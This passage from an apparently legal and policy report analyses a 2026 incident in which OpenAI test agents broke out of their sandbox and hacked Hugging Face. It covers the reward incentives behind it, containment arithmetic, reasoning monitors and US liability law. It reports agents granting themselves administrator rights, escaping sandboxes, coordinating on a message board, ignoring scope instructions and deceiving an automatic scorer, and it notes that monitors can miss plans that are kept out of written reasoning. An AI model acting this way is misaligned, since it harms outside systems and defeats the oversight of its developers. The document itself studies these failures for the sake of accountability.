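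Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work, so the effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate. Wijk and colleagues report that the people who built the test put the share of impossible targets higher, at 30 to 40 per cent. If they are right, models have at some point correctly answered roughly 70 to 160 tasks that can't be done in the intended way, presumably by another route. But the estimate may be too high.

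Impossible tasks explain why the agents got stuck but not why they responded with attacks, which OpenAI traces to training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. Such probing became more frequent as the July prototype trained, and was especially common when tools the agents expected were missing or broken. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that another research model had tried to get around its sandbox after its permitted connection failed.

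The rewards probably caused the increase, but proving it would require training the model again without them. Scott Alexander gave a similar explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before either technical report came out. He argued that companies want agents that finish tasks, so they reward finished tasks, and the agents come to pursue success by means nobody intended. Alexander grants that OpenAI may have botched its test environment and that a hacking test suggests to the model that it should hack, but he still considers the incident a case of misalignment. To people who say the AI was only doing what it was told, he replies that misalignment was always going to work that way.

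A developer can't simply penalize every shortcut a model takes in training. OpenAI says it often wants an intelligent agent to find hidden efficiencies, which makes it difficult to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts.

Some remedies involve neither the network nor the model's training. OpenAI could have left out the 198 unsolved tasks, which might have removed most of the agents' reason for going to the board. But those tasks are the ones that would reveal a new ability, so the company would have learned less about its most capable model. Shorter runs have the same drawback. OpenAI would lose less information by telling agents that they may report a task as impossible and stop, though it isn't clear how many would do so.

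### A calculation with invented numbers

A developer can reduce how often its agents try to break out or how often those attempts succeed. A simple mathematical model compares the two approaches. Its numbers are invented, and only the relations between them matter.

Expected breaches = runs × chance that a run attempts a breach × chance that containment fails

Suppose an agent attempts a breach in 1 per cent of 10,000 runs, which is 100 attempts. To succeed, it has to get through three layers of containment, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of attempts, so the developer should expect 0.1 breaches.

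| Invented case | Attempts | Chance that containment fails | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers, each failing 10% of the time | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| The same layers against a more capable model, each failing 20% of the time | 100 | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| Layers failing 10% of the time, but one shared flaw defeats all three in 5% of attempts | 100 | about 5.1% | about 5.1 |
| The shared flaw, with a tenth of the attempts | 10 | about 5.1% | about 0.5 |
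| The shared flaw, with containment failing a tenth as often | 100 | about 0.5% | about 0.5 |

In the second row, a more capable model doubles the failure rate of each layer, and expected breaches increase eightfold. The developer would need five such layers to bring them back below 0.1.

In the third row, the shared flaw multiplies the expected breaches by about fifty. A fourth layer with the same flaw would hardly help, because it would fail when the others did, but a fourth layer without the flaw that failed 10 per cent of the time would cut the expected breaches to about 0.5. OpenAI reached the same conclusion after its package service gave agents a way round its other network controls in July. It now says controls must be independent of one another and nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

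As the last two rows show, a tenfold cut in attempts has the same effect as a tenfold cut in containment failures, so the choice between them depends on what each costs and how reliably the developer can achieve it.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which isn't true if agents share discoveries. Suppose there is no shared flaw and the 100 attempts come one after another, but once an agent succeeds, every later agent learns how and succeeds too. The chance of at least one breach is still about 10 per cent, but the expected number of breaches rises from 0.1 to about 4.9.

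The two remedies are then no longer equally effective. Making containment fail a tenth as often lowers the figure to about 0.5, while cutting the number of attempts to a tenth lowers it to about 0.05, because fewer agents are looking for the flaw and fewer are there to use it. This favours work on the model's behaviour, but it also favours keeping agents from communicating, a containment measure that would return the figure to 0.1.

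An attempt rate of 1 per cent is plausible. If OpenAI launched 50,000 agents in July, the 700 that joined the attack were 1.4 per cent of them.

The model includes the number of breaches but not their size. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic says that safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents become more capable and get more access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now grants that access routinely. If breaches become a tenth as common but ten times as damaging, the expected harm stays the same.

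### OpenAI's two counterfactuals

OpenAI has published two results that suggest a developer can do a lot without changing the model. The first is that attempts to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when models run with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's products instead of the sparser ones that researchers use. In the invented example, a hundredfold drop would reduce the 100 attempts to one and the 5.1 expected breaches to about 0.05.

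No outsider has replicated this result, and OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It names ChatGPT's set-up in one part of the technical report and that of Codex, its coding product, in another. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Even if the result holds, when 5 per cent of 20,000 agents would otherwise attempt a breach, a hundredfold drop still leaves ten, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

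Still, telling a model to leave everyone else's computers alone would take little effort, and a developer could still measure whether the model can exploit a particular program. OpenAI's product filters would have prevented the test instead of making it safer, because they would have flagged the hacking tasks themselves as unsafe. But models may not follow such instructions. The agents in July already had an instruction that limited them to the assigned weakness, and hundreds of them ignored it.

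OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has checked this either. Engineers can more easily build a monitor that catches an incident they already know about than one that catches the next incident.

This kind of monitoring works only if the model writes its plans down, as the agents in July did. OpenAI describes them as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the automatic scorer, and found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. If a model had kept such plans out of its written reasoning, the monitor might have had nothing to report. OpenAI also uses a second model to review actions instead, checking any step that needs special permission. In preliminary experiments, this safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run that OpenAI tried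 it on.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz accepts monitoring as one defence among several but rejects it as a medium- or long-term answer. He was writing about the earlier internal model that kept trying to leave its sandboxes, and he praises OpenAI for taking it offline. If a company knows that its models will get round restrictions whenever they can, he doesn't accept a plan to catch them each time while they get better at it. He says that a company that keeps patching the latest symptom is sitting on a time bomb.

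### Rules on practice or rules on models?

If OpenAI's figures are even roughly right, they support regulating developers' practices. The same model did far less harm in tests when the company gave it different software and instructions, and an inspector could check both. But the rules would have to go beyond the security team's work and cover the instructions agents receive, whether their tasks can be done, how long they may run and who reads their reasoning.

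The head of Coder, a software vendor, would focus on the sandbox. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, he argues that the July incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox, and that the hard part is telling good sandboxes from bad ones. He favours a scoring system, published in March 2026 and still under review, that divides a sandbox into seven layers, such as network access and password handling. It grades each layer from 0, where nothing enforces the limit, to 4, where the limit is built into the structure.

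A regulator could use a score for the sandbox, but the score alone doesn't show whether the sandbox is strong enough for the model inside it. A sandbox with the same score might be more than adequate for a model that writes marketing copy and far too weak for one that finds unknown flaws in software, much as laboratories need stricter containment for more dangerous pathogens. A sensible containment rule therefore has to refer to the model, and somebody has to test what the model can do and how often it oversteps.

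Good behaviour can't replace containment either. As OpenAI points out, models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Developers have to run a model to teach it good behaviour, so they can't rely on that behaviour from the start. Nobody knows how to guarantee that the training will work, so no company could reliably comply with a law that simply required aligned models.

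A law could instead require developers to measure how often a model oversteps during training and to stop when the rate passes a threshold. This would have been useful with the July prototype, because OpenAI did not establish that probing had increased until it reviewed the records afterwards. A developer that had tracked the rate as it rose could have paused the run, corrected the rewards or moved the model into stricter containment.

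OpenAI has since taken a similar step voluntarily. In August it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If the company had thought better containment was enough, it could have started the large run as soon as the new network controls were ready.

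In August, OpenAI promised alignment tests throughout a model's life, including for models it never means to release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, is less clear about testing during research. It lists sandboxes as the protection at that stage, and alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using a model internally. A statute that followed the November list without the August promise would make containment the main protection when models are least finished.

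## What does general law already require of a company whose AI breaks into someone else's systems?

Laws that don't mention AI can still apply to a company whose software breaks into other people's computers. Courts and regulators have dealt with runaway barges, leaking gas wells and hacked hotel chains under rules that aren't specific to any industry. On 16 November 2026, California used such rules to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

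### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the person suing has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused damage that the law compensates. Hugging Face could bring such a claim against OpenAI, and so could a user whose private file an agent downloaded. If either won, the court would order OpenAI to pay them.

Duty is probably the easiest element of a negligence claim to establish. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, everyone must generally use ordinary care in managing their property. Companies often escape liability when a criminal outside their control does the damage, but OpenAI was running these agents itself. It would be strange if giving its software more autonomy reduced the care a company owed.

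Breach means falling below the standard of care. Judge Learned Hand put the test into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. On his formula, a company owes a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more accurate to compare B with the expected harm that the precaution would avoid.

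Suppose that when OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, there was a 10 per cent chance that agents would break into another company, and that a break-in would cost outsiders $40 million. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Precaution on 7 July | Burden on OpenAI | Chance of a break-in with it | Expected harm avoided | Does OpenAI owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the agents' written reasoning | $0.2 million | 5% | $2 million | Yes |
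| Cut all outgoing connections first | $1.5 million | 1% | $3.6 million | Yes |
| Cancel the tests | $20 million | 0% | $4 million | No |

OpenAI might have to take both of the cheaper precautions. If monitoring had already lowered the chance to 5 per cent, cutting the connections would lower it to 0.5 per cent. That would cost $1.5 million and still avoid $1.8 million of expected harm.

The answer changes if the chance of a break-in looked smaller on 7 July. At 2 per cent, cutting the connections would avoid only about $0.7 million in expected harm, and OpenAI could reasonably have gone ahead without doing it. The outcome of a trial would therefore depend largely on what the company should have believed that day. OpenAI could not easily defend itself by saying its leaders did not know about the agents' message board, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees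 learn in the course of their work.

No jury would have real figures for any of this, and American juries usually hear an instruction about reasonable care instead of a formula. The formula is still useful because it shows which facts matter. Nguyen and colleagues' argument from management's decisions is, in legal terms, mostly about breach.

Following normal industry practice wouldn't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care, though the company could raise it as a defense. Its spokesman said California's suit seemed to "single out OpenAI over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio to pick up the weather forecast, and few tugs at the time did. Judge Learned Hand held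 the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and available device.

Industry custom is still evidence of what counts as reasonable care, and so is a company's own practice. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of the coding agents its staff used, so it would struggle to argue that monitoring its most dangerous tests was too burdensome.

Causation looks fairly strong because the agents got out within about a day of the restart. OpenAI could point to flaws in Hugging Face's systems and credentials users had left exposed. In most US states, that would reduce the award without defeating the claim.

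A negligence claim is most likely to fail on the question of damage. American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury to the claimant's body or property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a leaking gas storage facility lost customers when thousands of residents moved out. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses couldn't recover their lost income in negligence, partly because it saw no clear way to limit such claims once they were allowed.

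Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly staff time, outside help and customers' trust. It could argue that the agents damaged its property by taking over its servers, which is a stronger claim than the shops near the gas leak had. A user whose private data an agent only read would find it harder to show any loss. A lawsuit over 17,000 posts on a quiet German wiki is also unlikely.

Even if the damages are small, a person who sues can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, which the outside researchers who visited OpenAI in August could not do. A lawsuit may be the most likely way for the public to learn who approved the restart.

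### Strict liability

Under negligence law, victims get no compensation if the company took reasonable care. In the invented example, a company that monitored its agents and cut the connections would still leave a 0.5 per cent chance of a $40 million loss, or $200,000 of expected harm. The victims would bear that loss under negligence law, whereas under strict liability the company would pay for it.

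American courts impose strict liability for what they call abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, activities. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity qualifies:

- It carries a high risk of some harm.
- The harm is likely to be great.
- Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
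- The activity is not a matter of common usage.
- It is inappropriate to the place where it happens.
- Its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste, which remain risky however careful everyone is. He says developers describe their own safeguards as imperfect. He would let victims recover the whole loss from either the company that hosts a model or the one that uses it.

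The main objection, which Porcaro acknowledges, is that courts developed the doctrine for physical harm. The newer *Restatement (Third)* makes a significant risk of physical harm part of the test, and stolen data and the cost of rebuilding a server don't fit that test well. Porcaro thinks courts could stretch the doctrine, especially where a computer attack causes physical damage. He also notes that this is state law, so a state legislature could extend it.

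The reasonable-care factor is a bigger obstacle to strict liability than Porcaro allows. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The appeals court refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak. OpenAI could make the same argument about careful maintenance of its sandbox. A claimant who argues that ordinary precautions would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in has a good negligence case but a poor one for strict liability. Arguing that nobody can yet control such models has the opposite effect. A claimant can plead both negligence and strict liability, but the evidence for one tends to weaken the other.

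Strict liability would also discourage testing more than negligence law does, because the company would pay even for the harm that careful tests cause.

### Unfair practices and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices and unfair ones. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

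1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The Commission has applied this test to computer security for years. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and, according to the FTC, stole more than 619,000 customers' payment details. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over data security and had never told companies what security it required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. It held that the statute itself gave companies fair notice that they must weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of better security, a test close to Hand's formula.

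The Hugging Face facts fit the test less well. Wyndham lost its own customers' card numbers, whereas OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The FTC would have to rely on injury to Hugging Face's users, or on injury that was likely even if it didn't happen. It could reasonably argue that such injury was likely, since agents with administrator access to a company that many developers depend on could have done far more damage. Users could hardly have avoided the injury, except those who had left their credentials exposed. OpenAI would say that its tests benefit everyone by revealing dangerous abilities, but the FTC would only need to show that testing without adequate monitoring had no such benefit.

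The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the agency's easiest way of recovering money for consumers. The agency usually obtains an order that governs the company's future conduct, with penalties if the company disobeys.

Such an order can be thrown out if its wording is too vague. LabMD, a small medical laboratory, had exposed a file with the details of about 9,300 patients through file-sharing software on an employee's computer. The FTC ordered it to set up a security programme that was "reasonably designed" to protect such data. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out the order because it did not tell the company to do or stop doing anything specific. A judge deciding whether LabMD had disobeyed it would have had only the opinions of rival experts to use as a standard.

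An order telling OpenAI to use "reasonable containment" would have the same weakness. The order could avoid it by requiring specific measures, such as blocking all outgoing connections from high-risk tests, or stopping a test within 30 minutes of a severe alarm unless staff can show that the alarm is false. *LabMD* binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but its practical point applies anywhere. A court can decide whether a company broke a vague duty to be reasonable, but an order meant to prevent the next incident has to specify what the company must do.

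That gives some support to people who want specific containment standards, though the standards needn't be in a statute. The FTC could take them from OpenAI's own plan or an industry standard and write them into its orders. But each order binds only one company, usually after something has gone wrong.

*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency had not yet said whether it had found any violation. In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials, content about their privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that it also plans to question top executives. The request for marketing materials suggests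 that the agency is considering deception as well as unfairness.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said he avoids treating AI tools like people. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quotes him as saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. That is sensible, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. It is harder to say what a company owes the public when it knows its tool may do things nobody told it to do.

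### California's lawsuit

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI was "well aware" of the models' unpredictability, so the state doesn't need to explain why the agents misbehaved. On the state's account, a developer that knows its models may deceive people and break rules has more reason to contain them, so evidence of an AI-specific failure strengthens the claim that the organisation failed too.

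The first of California's two claims is under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state says that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were under strict control and constant oversight, and then failed to follow its own policies. A deception claim depends on such assurances, so it would be weaker against a company that had given none.

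California's other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that interferes with a whole community, such as polluting a river. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's argument that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. The doctrine is attractive because it lets a court order the defendant to end the danger before anyone else gets hurt. Judges disagree about how broadly it applies. A California appeals court accepted it against companies that had promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in 2021 against an opioid maker.

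OpenAI told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, so Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" may give the wrong impression.

The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted each of the 17,000 events that Hugging Face recorded, they would owe $85 million. A court order to change its practices could matter more to OpenAI than either sum.

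California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, saying the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and has published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when California filed the suit.

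### Other states and Congress

Eight other states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the suits as claims that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. Iowa and Nebraska also cite the Hugging Face attack. Arkansas asks its court to halt "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented", as quoted in Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. These suits, like the one Florida filed before the break-in, are mainly about ChatGPT's conversations, so the states could win or settle them without OpenAI changing its sandboxes.

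Two more states have demanded documents about the attack. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena over what he called a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards. Baker (2026) reported in November that Delaware had also served a subpoena, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Nguyen and colleagues also list an investigation by Montana.

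A private suit goes further than any of these. Days before California sued, the advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits reportedly sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development.

Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a US Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on 9 September. In a letter, he accused OpenAI of redacting important details and being "reckless" in continuing its tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. TechSpot reported that he wanted answers to 16 questions by 1 October. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also wrote a letter on 9 September, complaining of reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

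House members have also asked questions. Greg Casar, a Democrat, wrote to ask about "any potential negligence" and later called OpenAI's reply insufficient because it left out the logs he had requested. In his second letter, he wrote that the reply nevertheless revealed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices". The Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing in August.

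Congress can expose facts and write new law, but it can't fine OpenAI or compensate Hugging Face. Hawley will probably lose his chairmanship in January because Democrats won a Senate majority in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and outside groups expect Democratic oversight to include how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

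### Computer-crime law

A prosecutor would have a simple case against a person who did what the agents did to Hugging Face. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The agents used other people's credentials, ran commands on production servers and copied private code.

It is hard to identify anyone who intended the intrusion. An AI model cannot be prosecuted because it is not a legal person. A company can commit crimes through its employees, but there is no evidence that any employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems or knew at the time that they had. The Act also punishes people who cause damage recklessly or even without fault, but only if they accessed the computer intentionally. Victims can sue under the Act for their losses, but they too must prove a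 violation.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap, because its basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised.

A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI deliberately avoided finding out, which courts can treat as knowledge. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were moving through parts of the company's own network where they didn't belong, but that is not the same as knowing that other agents would attack a different company two weeks later. The argument would be much stronger against a developer that had already identified such an attack and kept running the same agents with the same connections.

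Carelessness alone doesn't make someone a hacker, and that is probably right, because otherwise an engineer who mistyped an address could go to prison. But it also means a serious intrusion can happen without anyone committing the offence that normally covers it. Computer-crime law still applies to people who deliberately use agents to attack others.

### Data-protection and breach-notification law

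After a break-in, the law mostly places duties on the victim. Every US state requires companies to notify people when an intruder obtains certain personal information about them, such as a name with a Social Security number. This duty generally falls on the company that holds the data. Hugging Face therefore had to find out whether the data the agents took included its users' details. The state statutes imposed no similar duty on OpenAI as the source of the intrusion.

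This arrangement makes sense when the intruder is a criminal, who is unlikely to notify the victims, but less sense when it is a program belonging to a known company that has detailed logs of what the program copied. A duty to report breaches is of little use when the breached organisation doesn't know about the breach, as the Australian case showed.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility in much the same way. It places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk. Article 33 requires the controller to report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Regulators can fine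 a company that breaks these rules up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Hugging Face would be the controller of the data on its own site, or would be processing it for a customer who was the controller. OpenAI's position is less clear. A regulator could argue that once OpenAI's agents had copied a private dataset onto systems OpenAI controlled, the company was processing any personal data in the copy without a lawful basis. OpenAI could answer that nobody there had decided to collect the data and that the regulation doesn't apply to a research test run in the United States.

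Even if the regulator won, the GDPR would cover only part of the incident. It protects information about identifiable people, so it would apply to a user's login details but not to a company's source code or the answers to a hacking test. An agent that shut down a hospital's booking system could cause a breach under the GDPR, since losing access to personal data can count as one, but the hospital would again be the one required to report it.

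Negligence law may partly fill this gap. Someone who has created a danger, even innocently, generally has to take reasonable steps to limit the harm. A victim could argue that this duty required OpenAI to warn it promptly, but courts developed this duty around physical harm too, and the duty has no set deadline for a warning.

### OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware

OpenAI also has obligations that no other AI developer shares. When it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, still controlled by a non-profit, it needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates who consider the restructuring a loss for the public.

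The concessions deal with how the company makes decisions. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the corporation develops and deploys models, and can require precautions, including halting a release. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice.

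Restarting the cyber tests on 7 July was surely a safety and security decision. If someone approved it to avoid delaying a product, that could be evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But the rule binds directors, and nobody has said a director was involved. It is also unknown whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has never publicly explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers.

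In September, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance point by point. It found five of the 20 commitments kept and presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more. It rated three as potentially broken:

- the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions
- the promise to give the non-profit enough staff and resources
- the requirement that most of the corporation's directors be independent

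These ratings come from critics and rest on public information, so the word "potentially" is important. The coalition also found no public evidence that the part-time committee has its own staff to oversee the corporation. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who would sit only on the non-profit's board, and its first annual report on the mission was due around then.

OpenAI's agreements with two states let them ask whether profit influenced a decision about containment, even if nobody has suffered a loss and the model isn't for sale. Negligence law can reach such management decisions only after a loss. But the agreements exist because OpenAI began as a charity and needed permission to restructure. Meta and Google gave no such undertakings, so the states have no similar agreement to enforce against them.

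### Coverage and gaps

General law works best when a company's carelessness has caused a large, provable loss. It is probably weakest before anyone has been hurt. The lack of a clear duty for the company whose AI broke in to warn the victims is almost as serious a problem. AI statutes may fill some of these gaps where they apply.

| Route | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless isolation, monitoring or response that causes damage | Many purely financial losses, small harms spread over many victims, and harm despite reasonable care |
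| Strict liability | Harm from abnormally dangerous activities, however careful the company was | Probably most data theft and financial loss, unless courts or legislatures extend the doctrine |
| FTC Act | Practices likely to injure consumers, and misleading claims about safety | Harm with little connection to consumers, and usually fines for a first violation |
| California's unfair-competition and nuisance claims | Unfair or misleading practices and dangers to the public, with orders to change them | Uncertain until a court rules, and limited to the defendants in the case |
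| Computer-crime law | People who deliberately use an agent to break in | Intrusions that no person intended |
| Data-protection and breach-notification law | Personal data, mainly through duties on whoever holds it | Source code and other non-personal data, and usually any duty on the source of the intrusion to warn the victim |
| OpenAI's restructuring commitments | How OpenAI's directors make safety decisions, including about unreleased models | Every other developer |

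## What do AI laws already require about security inside the companies?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law for the companies that train the most capable AI models. These laws can apply before anyone is hurt, when general law is weakest. They require developers to plan for dangers from their models and to report certain incidents to a public authority. But none requires a developer to tell an outside organisation that the developer's AI has broken into its computers.

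California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it already applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety frameworks and audits from 2028. The EU AI Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

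| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Does it reach internal-only models? | Yes, apart from reports due at release | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | Yes, apart from reports due at release | Doubtful |
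| Inward security | The developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights | The same, "in detail" | The same as California | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Containment | Only as part of managing catastrophic risk | The same | The same | Through a general duty to reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay", which the Code of Practice turns into 2 to 15 days |
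| Who checks? | State officials, with no compulsory audit | A new state office, with no compulsory audit | An independent auditor every year, and state officials | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Safety frameworks in California

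SB 53 mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law lists ten topics that the framework must cover, and two of them relate directly to the incidents of 2026.

One requirement concerns a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model. The developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", which covers dishonest employees as well as foreign spies.

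SB 53 also requires the developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. This is the closest the law comes to a duty to contain models. However, a risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer that expected its agents to do at most $40 million of damage to another company could leave that danger out of its framework.

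The passage on weights has no damage threshold of its own, although the statute defines the whole framework as protocols for catastrophic risk. Neither passage sets a minimum standard, so a developer must describe its approach but can describe a weak one. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the law "very light-touch". The law is a management-based rule without the regular outside checks that such rules usually include.

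SB 53 covers models that nobody outside the company can use. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, and a large developer's framework must apply to all of its frontier models. OpenAI's internal-only prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably qualified as a frontier model. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report on it, because that duty begins only when a developer makes a model available to others.

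OpenAI could still argue that running a model in a test is development, not "internal use". That reading would be strained with tens of thousands of agents running, but the statute doesn't define the term. Its meaning also affects reporting, because large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so the state may receive warnings that the public never sees.

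The law also requires a large developer to give employees who deal with critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report dangers. The developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

This could help with failures like the one at OpenAI, where one team noticed the agents' message board in May but the leaders who dealt with the July takeover didn't know about it. But employees can use the channel only to report a breach of the statute or a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and a message board full of stray files might not have looked like either. Quarterly sharing would also have been slow, since agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers less than seven weeks after the team noticed the board.

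### Was the break-in a "critical safety incident"?

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
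4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". An evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour doesn't count.

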